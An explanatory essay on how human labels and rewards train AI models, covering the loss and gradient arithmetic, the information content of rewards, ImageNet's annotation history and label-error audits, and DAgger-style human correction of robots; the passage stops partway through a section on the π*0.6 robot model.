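# Human feedback as a bottleneck in training AI

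## How labels and rewards change a model

In machine learning, human feedback is information people give about a model's outputs, which a training algorithm uses to change the model. People name the object in a photograph, take control of a robot that is going wrong, pick the better of two chatbot answers, or write the criteria a program will use to grade a legal memo. Anyone who does this work for training, whether a crowd worker or a surgeon, is an annotator. Today's chatbot models learn most of what they know from text that people wrote for other reasons. That text doesn't show which answers a developer would want, so developers have had to ask people. But people are slow, cost money, make mistakes, and can't judge some kinds of work.

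Human feedback usually reaches a model as a label, which is the right answer attached to an example, or as a reward, which is a score for something the model did. Both change the model through the same kind of arithmetic.

### A label, worked through

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them. For example, a network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes computes three scores for each photograph, one per category. It uses three scores rather than one because the categories have no order. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of clothes numbered 1 to 10, where a prediction of 5.5 would fall halfway between a coat and a sandal. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the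 sum of all the results.

Suppose the model gives the photograph probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox, and an annotator has labelled it "dog". The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the model was. It is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label, which here is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. The loss would be 0.11 if that probability were 0.9 and zero if it were 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

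A UC Berkeley lecture on softmax regression shows why a simpler loss, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, fails. If the probability of the correct label, "dog", rises from 0.20 to 0.21 and the answer is still wrong, the loss stays at 1, so the algorithm can't detect the improvement. The negative logarithm of that probability does fall slightly.

The gradient is the list of slopes, which measure how fast the loss would rise if each score rose. For this loss, each slope is the probability the model gave minus the probability it should have given, which is 1 for the label and 0 for everything else. So the gradient on the three scores is (0.7, 0.2 − 1, 0.1), or (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). Training moves each score against its slope, so one full step would lower the cat score by 0.7, raise the dog score by 0.8 and lower the fox score by 0.1. The probabilities would then be about 0.39, 0.50 and 0.10,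 and the loss would fall from 1.61 to 0.69.

Real steps are much smaller, and the algorithm can't set the scores directly. It works backwards through the formula to find the slope for every parameter, then shifts each parameter slightly. University of Toronto course notes show that the slope is zero when the predicted probability matches the target, so a photograph that the model already labels correctly with near certainty barely changes the parameters.

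The annotator's one-word label produced an error signal for every category, giving the direction and size of the change to each score. An incorrect label would have produced an equally specific signal. If the annotator had mistaken the dog for a fox, the gradient would have been (0.7, 0.2, −0.9), and the model would have moved away from the right answer. Supervised learning repeats this calculation over a large set of labelled examples, some of them labelled incorrectly.

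### From pictures to text

A language model does the same calculation with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lecture slides from Stanford (2025) use the line "So long and thanks for all" as an example. The model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word, "the". During pretraining, the first and longest stage, people don't have to write these labels, because the next word is already in the text.

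What comes out is a model that continues text, which is not quite the same as one that answers questions. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, open their chapter on further training with the failures of models that have only ever learned to predict the next word. The most direct remedy is for people to write demonstrations, complete examples of a good response to a request, and for developers to train the model on those. The name for this is supervised fine-tuning. It has no special loss: a University of Waterloo lecture gives it the same next-token loss as pretraining, except that the sum usually skips the request, so that the model learns to answer users and not to imitate their questions. For a request *x* and a demonstration of *T* tokens the loss is

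$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

which is the dog calculation done *T* times. An answer of 300 words comes to perhaps 400 tokens, and so to 400 labels, each with a push on every token in the vocabulary.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, name two weaknesses of training on demonstrations. The first is that it depends heavily on the quality of the demonstrations. The second is that errors compound. During training the model always continues from the demonstrator's text, but in use it continues from its own, so an early mistake can lead to a situation that no demonstration covers, where another mistake is more likely.

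### A reward, worked through

Reinforcement learning (RL) can train a model without demonstrations. In *CS 7643*, a deep learning course at Georgia Tech, Batra explains that the data for supervised learning include the desired output, whereas an RL system learns to act from evaluative feedback. The model, called the policy, produces an output and receives a reward, which the algorithm uses to make similar outputs more or less likely. The reward may come from a person, from a program that checks the answer, or from a second model that predicts what people would prefer.

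The obstacle is the one from the Berkeley lecture, that "right" and "wrong" have no slope. The policy-gradient method gets round this by never differentiating the reward at all. It lets the model pick an answer at random according to its probabilities, works out the push that would make that answer more likely, and multiplies the push by the reward:

$$\text{update} = R \times \nabla \log \pi(a)$$

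Here *a* is the answer the model picked, π(*a*) is the probability it had of picking it, and *R* is the reward.

The model could also learn from the same photograph without seeing the label, by receiving a reward of 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. One time in five, it guesses "dog". The push towards "dog" is (−0.7, +0.8, −0.1), the same as the label gave, and the reward multiplies it by 1. The other four times, the model guesses "cat" or "fox", and the reward multiplies the push by 0, so the model doesn't change. On average, the model moves in the same direction as it would with the label, but only a fifth as far.

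Most systems subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average score of several attempts at the same task, so that failures also change the model. With a baseline of 0.5, a guess of "cat" scores −0.5 and the push becomes (−0.15, +0.10, +0.05). This correctly lowers cat, but it raises fox as well as dog, because the score for a wrong guess doesn't distinguish between them. That is a small loss with three categories, but when a model chooses among a hundred thousand possible tokens, a push away from one wrong answer does little to move it toward the right one.

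In a language model, the action is a whole response, and a single reward scales the update to the probability of every token in it. If a 2,000-token solution receives a reward of 1, its false starts become more likely along with the step that solved the problem.

Supervised fine-tuning and RL are more similar than they look. Jiang and colleagues write supervised fine-tuning as RL with a reward of 1 divided by the model's own probability of the demonstrated answer. If the model guesses "dog" one time in five, the reward is 5, which exactly offsets how rarely it makes that guess. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) presents a version in which the text comes from a teacher and every token has a fixed score of 1. That score is a fair description of training on demonstrations, which treats every word as correct, including typos and digressions.

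*Delightful Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026) compared labels with rewards by training the same small network on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The network either received the label for each image or guessed a digit and learned only whether the guess was right. It learned faster with labels. This was partly because random guesses make the updates noisy, and more guesses per image would average out the noise. But across a batch of images, even the average over unlimited guesses points in a different direction from the labels' gradient. Rewards weight each image by the network's current probability of guessing it correctly, so an image at 99% gets about twice the weight of one at 50%, whereas labels weight them equally. Osband's method shrinks the updates from unlikely guesses that turn out wrong and keeps those from unlikely guesses that turn out right. It closed roughly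 half of the gap between rewards and labels.

Besides being noisier than a label, a reward concentrates training on what the model can nearly do already. If the model never guesses an image correctly, the rewards for that image don't move it towards the right answer.

### Counting bits

Information theory measures a label's information in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit when both answers are equally likely. In general, an outcome of probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so the label "dog", to which the model gave a probability of 0.2, carries 2.3 bits.

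A yes-or-no reward provides the most information, an average of 1 bit per attempt, when successes and failures are equally common. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, a success provides 4.3 bits because it is rare, while a failure provides only 0.07 bits because the model usually fails. The average is 0.29 bits per attempt. For a success rate of *p*, the average in bits is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

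| Chance that the model is right | Bits in a label | Bits in a yes-or-no reward, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 2.3 | 0.72 |
| 5% | 4.3 | 0.29 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |

The contrast is much greater when a model writes long responses. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord estimated that next-token prediction provides no more than 16 bits of information per token early in pretraining and about 3 bits for most of it. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives its single reward, or less than 0.0001 bits per token. Partial credit would raise the limit, since a 32-bit reward could in theory carry 32 bits of information, but Ord doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

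The totals for a whole training run are small too. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example of training on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, that makes about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, learned from 5.3 million attempts, so from at most 5.3 million bits. Thinking Machines also tested whether a model can learn so little information by training few parameters. It froze a language model of 8 billion parameters and trained only an add-on of about 3 million. RL on maths problems worked just as well as when it trained the entire model. This result fits the argument but is not a strong test of it, since 3 million parameters is still far more than 320,000 bits require.

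All of these numbers are upper limits. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, a model may not absorb everything a signal contains, and some of what it does absorb has little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

### Many bits, or the right ones

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) builds an argument on that last point. A written solution to a maths problem contains the method, but it also contains the writer's phrasing, layout and habits, and the loss penalises the model for failing to predict any of it. The demonstration doesn't mark which features made the solution correct, so the model has to store everything. In RL, the model's own attempts also contain irrelevant variation, but the reward helps separate it from what matters. Features that help solve the problem are correlated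 with high rewards, while the effects of irrelevant features cancel out over many fresh attempts because those features appear in successes and failures alike. From *k* attempts at a problem with a yes-or-no reward, the model gets at most *k* bits of useful information, all of it about the task.

The paper hypothesizes that demonstrations force a model to store more than rewards do. If so, fine-tuning on demonstrations should suffer more than RL when the model has little room to store anything. To test this, the team froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7.6 billion parameters, and trained an add-on of as few as 13 parameters (26 bytes) on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Before this training, the model solved 76% of the test problems. RL raised that to 91% with 13 trained parameters and 95% with 120, while supervised fine-tuning reached 83% and 84%. Supervised fine-tuning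 needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL. The RL run used at most 90,000 yes-or-no rewards (7,500 problems, four attempts each, three passes), and with 13 parameters, everything the model retained from them fit in 208 bits.

That is a striking result, and there are reasons to be careful with it. It concerns maths only. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same effect, and Morris and colleagues mention the possibility that Qwen had met similar problems in pretraining. Their own best guess at how 13 numbers could be enough is that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. The starting point is also slippery: elsewhere the paper lists the same untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K, a figure from another group's set-up, so some of the jump from 76% may be a matter of prompts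 and answer format. (Not all of it, probably. Across six maths benchmarks, after training on harder problems, 13 parameters raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training the full model gave 55.2%.)

The comparison also changed two things at once. The supervised runs learned from solutions that somebody else had written, while the RL runs learned from the model's own attempts, and the paper concedes that supervised training on a model's own outputs might behave differently. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that labels itself speculative, claims that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts still does worse than RL, even though the loss then covers every token. It proposes much the same explanation, that the few bits in a reward all concern success, while most of the many bits in a text concern something else. The post has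 no experiment of its own to support this. It adds that a few bits about success are enough only when the model is already close to doing the task, which the table of bits makes plausible. Nobody could teach a model English from scratch with yes-or-no rewards, because almost no attempt would succeed.

That post also relies on an assumption, given in a footnote, that the reward is always correct. This matters a great deal when people supply the reward. If an annotator gives the wrong verdict one time in ten, at random, each verdict carries only about 0.53 bits even in the best case, where the model succeeds half the time. Random mistakes at least cancel out over many attempts. But if annotators share a consistent bias, such as scoring longer answers higher, length correlates with reward just as real quality does, and the cancelling that Morris and colleagues rely on won't remove the effect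 of length.

Counting labels is also a problem for demonstrations, because their labels overlap. In *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, Yao, Dou and Liu (2026) studied a set-up in which a small student model writes a response and a stronger teacher model gives a signal at every token. They collected 64 responses to one maths problem, kept them fixed, and varied how much of each response carried the signal, from the first 128 tokens to all 7,168. Extending the signal beyond the first 1,024 tokens barely improved test accuracy.

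To test whether the student simply had less to learn from later tokens, the team split the first 4,096 tokens into four equal blocks and trained on one block at a time. Training on a block removed about 92% of the disagreement between student and teacher within that block, and between 46.5% and 70.4% of the disagreement in the other blocks. The student could therefore have learned from the first block much of what it could learn from the fourth.

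The teacher was a model rather than a person, the student had only 1.5 billion parameters, and both tests used a single problem, so the exact percentages may not hold in other settings. But it seems likely that for text people write, too, 400 labels from one answer are less useful than 400 labels from 400 different answers. A developer who pays for demonstrations by the word will therefore buy a lot of repetition. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment that is consistent with this, in which 1,000 varied, high-quality demonstrations were enough for a model to match much larger ones at following instructions.

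### What counts as a bottleneck

A bottleneck is the input that limits the result, so adding more of it helps while adding more of anything else does little. To test whether human feedback is the bottleneck in a training run, one would hold the model and computing power fixed and ask whether the result would improve if annotators supplied twice as many judgements, or the same number with half the mistakes.

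The most obvious limit on human feedback is quantity. The maths run at Thinking Machines used 320,000 rewards. A program can check final answers against known solutions, but a person who spent one minute on each would have needed more than 5,300 hours, or over two and a half years of full-time work. At 20 dollars an hour, that would cost about 107,000 dollars for one modest experiment, and more detailed feedback would cost more. Jiang and colleagues note that judging a model's reasoning step by step is often too difficult or too expensive, and that researchers instead use cheaper stand-ins such as whether the final answer is correct.

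The speed of human feedback can limit training even when money doesn't. In RL, when annotators score attempts that the current version of the model has just made, the next update has to wait for their scores. Having more annotators work in parallel shortens the wait, but not below the time one careful judgement takes.

If annotators' mistakes are independent, a developer can make labels more accurate by adding annotators. When three annotators each err 10% of the time, their majority vote errs 2.8% of the time. This stops working when the annotators lack the competence to judge the work, because they can't tell a sound proof from a plausible one or see the fault in a long program. Their mistakes are then no longer independent, since they tend to approve the same convincing wrong answers, and a majority vote will approve those answers too.

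## ImageNet and the errors in its labels

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs, each labelled with the name of something it shows. A group at Princeton University released the first part in 2009, and for most of the next decade ImageNet was the standard dataset for training and testing programs that recognise objects. Researchers have since rechecked its labels several times, with very different results.

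### How people labelled the images

The categories came from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, where "husky" sits under "working dog", "dog" and "carnivore". To find images, Deng, Dong and colleagues (*ImageNet*, 2009) typed the category names into several image search engines. The engines returned at most about a thousand images per query, so the team added words from broader categories ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced more than 10,000 candidates per category, but only about one search result in ten matched the category.

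People had to check the candidate images for each category and discard the wrong ones. The team first planned to use undergraduates, but the work would have taken too long. *Where have we been?* (Fei-Fei and Deng, 2017) bases its estimate on three people checking each of 10,000 candidates for each of 40,000 categories, at two images a second. That makes 600 million seconds, or 19 years for one person working without sleep (about 83 years of full-time work). The team instead used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Between 2007 and 2010, 49,000 workers from 167 countries checked the images.

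The workers saw a batch of candidate images with the definition of one category, and marked the images that contained it. Several workers judged each image independently, with more votes for harder categories. For each category, at least ten people first voted on a sample of images, which the team used to estimate the probability that a given set of votes was right. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97% probability that an image showed a cat, but only an 83% probability that it showed a Burmese cat. The remaining images went to one worker after another until the probability passed a threshold.

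When an independent group checked a sample of categories, 99.7% of the images were correct.

### Why the 2012 result needed so many labels

From 2010 the organisers ran a yearly competition on part of the collection. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the 2012 competition covered 1,000 categories, with 1,281,167 labelled images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for the final test. A program had five guesses at each test image and scored an error if none matched the label.

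A team from the University of Toronto finished far ahead in the official results from ImageNet (2012). Its neural network, now known as AlexNet, had an error rate of 16.4% using only the supplied images and 15.3% with extra images from the wider ImageNet collection. The runner-up had 26.2%. AlexNet learned its features from the pixels, while the runner-up, like most entrants, used features designed by people, such as local patterns of edges and texture, and trained only a simple classifier on them.

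Networks with many layers dated from the 1980s and had disappointed for decades. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton explain in a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that such networks had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation". Earlier sets of labelled images had mostly held tens of thousands of pictures. Even 1.2 million training images were few for a network with 60 million parameters. A label chosen from 1,000 equally likely categories carries about 10 bits, so the labels supplied about 12 million bits in total. Such a network can learn its training images individually and still fail on new ones, which is called overfitting. To limit this, the Toronto team trained on random crops and mirror images of each photograph. This nominally multiplied the training set by 2,048, though the copies were very similar.

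The labels made such a large network worth training, but they don't account for the whole result. The other teams had the same 1.28 million labelled images, so the ten-point lead came from the network and the two graphics processors that trained it for about a week. The extra labelled images lowered the error rate by only another 1.1 points. By 2016 the best error rate in the competition was about 3%, low enough for mistakes in the test labels to matter.

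### How many labels are wrong

Russakovsky and colleagues had checked 1,500 test images for mistakes and found five, or 0.3%. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found many more when they audited the test sets of ten popular datasets of images, text and audio.

Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so the researchers used a model to select which ones to check. Their method, confident learning, requires a model that was not trained on the labels being checked. It uses the model's probabilities to estimate how often annotators wrote one category when another was correct, and from that the total number of errors. It then flags that number of examples, starting with those whose given label has the lowest probability relative to the most likely alternative. It flagged 5,440 of ImageNet's 50,000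 validation images, which were used because the test labels are secret. Five Mechanical Turk workers looked at each flagged image and chose the given label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. If fewer than three chose the given label, the image counted as an error.

That check confirmed 2,916 errors in ImageNet, a rate of 5.8%. The error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the ten datasets, ranging from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10.1% for QuickDraw, a set of 50 million doodles.

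The workers had spent about five seconds on each image. Northcutt and colleagues then had experts spend 67 seconds per image on a sample that included images the method had not flagged, and 16% of the unflagged images also had a problem. This put the rate of problems for all of ImageNet's validation set near 20%. But in more than half of the unflagged images with a problem, the given label was right but so was another, as when a photograph shows both a desk and a computer mouse. Leaving out all such images lowers the experts' figure to about 9%.

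The most thorough check so far is *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained seven annotators, gave them related categories together, and had them draw a box around every object that stood out in each of the 50,000 images. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. In 3.8% of the images, nothing belonged to any of the 1,000 categories, and 33.3% showed objects from more than one category.

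| Check | What counted as an error | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| Russakovsky and colleagues, 1,500 test images | Wrong label | 0.3% |
| Northcutt and colleagues, crowd workers, flagged images only | Fewer than three of five workers chose the given label | 5.8% |
| Northcutt and colleagues, experts | Wrong label, or a second label also right | about 20% |
| Volkov and colleagues, all 50,000 validation images | Wrong label | about 12% |

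The choice of images is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.3% and 12%, since the organisers split the validation and test sets at random from one pool. More likely, the early checkers saw a picture next to a proposed label and approved it if it looked plausible. One photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, a different snake that looks almost the same to a non-expert. Volkov and colleagues identified it by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Five crowd workers with five seconds each would all approve the viper label. Even careful checks don't fully agree. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared the new annotations with an earlier human relabelling of the same images, and the two agreed about the original label for only 86% of them.

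Northcutt and colleagues scored 34 trained networks on the original and the corrected labels, and the ranking hardly changed, so the errors mattered little for choosing between models overall. But the ranking nearly reversed on the 1,428 images where workers had agreed on the model's suggested label over the original. With the corrected labels for these images, NASNet, a large network, fell from first place to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake its larger relative ResNet-50 on the whole test set if the share of such images grew from 2.9% to about 9%.

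They suggest that large networks learn the annotators' mistakes along with everything else. But ResNet-50 was used to flag the images, so the 1,428 are all images where ResNet-50's prediction differed from the label and people agreed with the prediction. This gives ResNet-50 and closely related models an advantage on these images. The idea is still sound, and other experiments explain when networks should learn such mistakes.

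### Random mistakes and systematic ones

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, with a random one. A standard network still reached 100% accuracy on the random labels, although they had expected training to stall because the labels no longer had any relation to the images. On new images, its accuracy was 9.8%, about chance. They also trained a network on ImageNet with random labels, and it learned 95.2% of more than a million labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

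A network can memorise wrong labels, so a low training loss is no evidence that the labels are right. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) describes the problem this creates for cleaning a training set. Once a model has fitted a wrong label, it predicts that label confidently, so checks based on its loss or confidence make the dataset look clean. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks which had perfectly memorised the same random labels still gave substantially different answers on images they had not seen, so they had not learned a common pattern from the noise.

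Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested how well networks learn when random labels are added to a dataset and all the correct ones are kept. On MNIST, a network trained with 100 random labels for every correct one still recognised more than 90% of new digits. About 10 of the 100 random labels for each image are right by chance, so the correct digit gets about 11 labels while each of the nine wrong digits gets about 10, and that difference was enough for the network to learn from.

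The arithmetic of the previous section shows why. Suppose a network trains on many photographs of dogs, and annotators label 60% of them "dog", 20% "cat" and 20% "fox", with the mistakes falling at random. The average slope on each score is the model's probability for that category minus the category's share of the labels. If the network starts with a probability of one third for each category, the average slopes for cat, dog and fox are (0.13, −0.27, 0.13). Perfect labels would give (0.33, −0.67, 0.33). The mistakes shrink the slopes to 40% of their size without changing their direction. Training settles where the average slopes reach zero, at 20% cat, 60% dog and 20% fox, so the network's best guess is "dog" every time, even though 40% of the labels were wrong.

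Now suppose that one dog in ten is a Shiba Inu, a reddish breed that looks rather like a fox, and that annotators label 70% of the Shibas "fox" and all other dogs correctly. Only 7% of all the labels are wrong. But the network can distinguish Shibas from other dogs, and for Shibas the starting slopes are (0.33, 0.03, −0.37), which push it towards "fox". It ends up assigning "fox" a probability of 70% for Shibas, so it classifies every Shiba as a fox and gets 10% of dogs wrong. That is worse than it did with 40% of the labels wrong at random, and more labels from the same annotators won't help.

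In practice, a network that trains until it fits every label also memorises some of the random mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues found that errors on new images rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels. Averaging out the errors also takes a lot of data. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones (22,000 labels in total), and about 10,000 when each came with 50 (510,000 in total). When they concentrated the wrong labels on particular digits, accuracy held up until the most common wrong digit was about as frequent as the right one, a point the Shiba labels had passed.

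Volkov and colleagues' results suggest that ImageNet's own mistakes are partly of the Shiba kind. They tested EVA-02, a strong image classifier trained on ImageNet labels, and GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model. On images with one object and a correct original label, EVA-02 was right 96.9% of the time and GPT-5.4 80.9%. On those where the original label was wrong, EVA-02 got 35.6% and GPT-5.4 46.1%, scored against the new labels. It's odd for the better classifier to lose by ten points unless its training had taught it some of the errors. (These are also harder images for everyone. And the annotators saw suggestions from multimodal language models in a later pass, which may have tilted some labels towards GPT-5.4's answers.)

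Voting can't remove such shared mistakes, and automatic detection often misses them too. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a benchmark of scanned documents, found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the test pages. Confident learning, an automatic method, estimated the error rate at 2% to 6% and caught between 10.5% and 22.8% of the wrong labels. Where non-specialists had consistently mislabelled a type of document, the model had learned their convention and predicted the wrong label with high confidence. The human review that found the errors took seven annotators about two years.

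### Old errors in new tests

As models improve, wrong labels account for a larger share of their apparent errors. People who build harder benchmarks often keep only the examples that current models are marked wrong on, and these can include mislabelled images. Guo measured how often this happens by running 66 classifiers over ImageNet's validation images. All 66 missed the same 1,892 images. Among those with a clear human verdict, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the full set. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind of hard example a benchmark builder wants.

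Published benchmarks have the same problem to varying degrees. ImageNet-Hard keeps images that a model failed on in all 324 crops, and Guo found that 32% of those taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. For ImageNet-A, people selected clear pictures of single objects from the images that models had failed on, and the figure was about 10%, no higher than in ImageNet itself. Correcting the labels for the ImageNet part of ImageNet-Hard moved the top ten models by at most two places, so here too label errors affect rankings less than scores.

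Language benchmarks inherit errors in a similar way. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) describes labels that nobody rechecks after release and that later benchmarks copy along with their mistakes. Land looked for these mistakes using item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates the test-takers' ability and the questions' properties. Of the questions it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the others. Some of these errors also end up in the data that developers use to train models of human preferences.

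Models can now help check labels. In a trial on difficult images where GPT-4o disagreed with trained annotators, the annotators accepted or adopted its answer about half the time. Volkov and colleagues conclude that a language model alone now labels better than an untrained crowd, and that trained people working with a model do better than either.

### Training without hand labels

Image models no longer need a million hand labels to learn what things look like. Some are trained on pictures from the web and their captions. The network is given a batch of images and a batch of captions and learns which belong together, so the captions serve as labels written by people who weren't working for the developer. To classify a new picture, the network compares it with the name of each category and picks the closest match. Guo's tests included 22 image–text models that classified pictures this way,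 with no training on ImageNet's labels.

Models that learn from captioned images are now about as accurate as those that learn from category labels. In Volkov and colleagues' comparison, SigLIP2-g, trained on captions, matched 86.7% of the original labels, and EfficientNetV2, trained on category labels, matched 87.1%. On the corrected labels, SigLIP2-g was ahead by 89.0% to 88.2%. Web captions also contain many mistakes, but Rolnick and colleagues' result gives reason to expect that the sheer number of captions will make up for them, as long as the mistakes aren't biased in the same direction.

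Another approach uses pictures without text, for example by training a network to fill in hidden parts of an image. The network learns to tell objects apart but not what people call them, so a developer still needs some labelled examples to attach the names. Labels also still improve accuracy somewhat. EVA-02, which used them, had the best score in the comparison, 91.4%.

People also have to label the test data. Northcutt and colleagues advise developers who can't afford good labels for all their data to accept worse ones for training and spend the money on the test set.

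## Robots corrected by people while they work

Each movement a robot makes changes what its cameras see next, so the situations in which it needs help depend on the mistakes it makes. Nobody can collect all of these situations in advance. A network that labels ImageNet photographs doesn't have this problem, because its predictions don't change the photographs.

Training usually starts with demonstrations. A person steers the robot's arms by remote control (teleoperation) while a computer records the camera images and the person's actions. A network then learns to predict the action from the image, a form of supervised learning called behaviour cloning. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025), an announcement from a company that builds robot-control models, reports that cloning easily gets a robot to succeed half the time, but that getting it to succeed every time is very hard. Errors compound,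 as they do in language models trained on demonstrations. For example, a slightly misplaced gripper can knock the object to an angle that no demonstrator had to deal with.

Skilled demonstrators rarely let the robot get into a bad position, so their recordings seldom show how to recover from one. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 3.68% of episodes in a sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, included such a recovery.

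### How fast the errors add up

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put numbers on this problem. Take a task of *T* steps and a cloned policy that picks a wrong action with probability *e* in the situations the expert gets into. Each step costs between 0 and 1. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the policy somewhere unfamiliar and every later step goes wrong too. There are *T* steps at which the first mistake could happen, each with a probability of at most *e*, and it ruins at most *T* steps. The expected extra cost, compared with the expert's, is therefore at most

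$$T \times e \times T = T^2 e$$

For *T* = 100 and *e* = 0.01, the bound is 100 mistakes, which is no help because a run has only 100 steps. The policy has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake. In the worst case, where it never recovers, the average run contains about 37 wrong steps. Ross and colleagues also give a formula for a milder case, a sequence in which each prediction builds on the last, and there the average is about 29. A policy that recovered immediately from every mistake would average one wrong step per run.

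The quadratic growth is easier to see when errors are rare. With *e* = 0.0001 and no recovery, a run of 100 steps contains about 0.5 wrong steps on average and a run of 200 steps contains about 2, so doubling the length of the task quadruples the average number of wrong steps.

Now suppose the policy has an error rate of *e* in the situations it gets into itself. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most

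$$u \, T e$$

where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the cost simply counts disagreements with the expert, *u* is at most 1 and the example comes to 1 mistake instead of 37. If a mistake takes five steps' worth of cost to repair, the bound is 5. But if a mistake can't be repaired at all, as when a robot drops a glass early on, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is back at 100.

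A policy's error rate also depends on the situations it faces. A policy that errs 1% of the time in the expert's tidy situations may err 5% of the time in the messier ones it gets itself into. Lowering the second rate requires someone to supply the right actions for those messier situations.

### DAgger

The algorithm that Ross and colleagues proposed for collecting those actions is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

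1. The expert performs the task, and the computer records each situation with the expert's action.
2. A policy learns to imitate these recordings.
3. The policy performs the task itself. For every situation it reaches, the expert gives the action they would have taken, whether or not the policy took it.
4. These new pairs join all the earlier ones, and a new policy trains on the whole collection.
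5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, and at the end the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In early rounds, the expert can also take control for some of the steps, because a bad first policy may otherwise mostly encounter situations that a better one never would.

The guarantee holds only if the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to *T* (or to *uT*, where mistakes have serious consequences) and some policy of the chosen type can do well across all the situations collected. The proof also assumes a loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks generally lack, so for modern robots the result is a good reason to try the method but doesn't guarantee that it will work.

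DAgger worked well on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, where the track floats in space and a kart can fall off at any point. A person supplied the correct steering for each game image. Cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the person's laps were all alike and never included a recovery from the edge. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and stopped falling after fifteen. Each round was one lap of about 1,000 images at five a second, so fifteen rounds took about 50 minutes of steering.

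In Super Mario Bros. the expert was a planning program. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned Mario never learned what to do when right up against one, and often got stuck there. DAgger fixed much of this by collecting the right action for those positions.

A person can supply the steering for a kart while someone else drives, because it is only one number. Doing the same for two robot arms with six joints each would be close to impossible. Robotics teams therefore often use human-gated DAgger, in which a person watches the robot, takes over when something goes wrong, and then hands control back. Only the actions during the takeover count as corrections. This is much easier for the person, but the robot gets no correction for mistakes the person misses.

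### Espresso, laundry and boxes

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) combined this kind of correction with reinforcement learning. Its model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It builds on a language-and-image model with 4 billion parameters, adds 860 million more for the movements, and controls two robot arms at 50 commands a second. Making an espresso for 200 seconds therefore takes 10,000 commands. The model issues them in batches, so it makes fewer separate decisions, but small errors still have plenty of time to grow.

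Pretraining used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robots. For each task, the model then learned from further demonstrations and started practising. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure. An expert operator watched some attempts and took over when needed.

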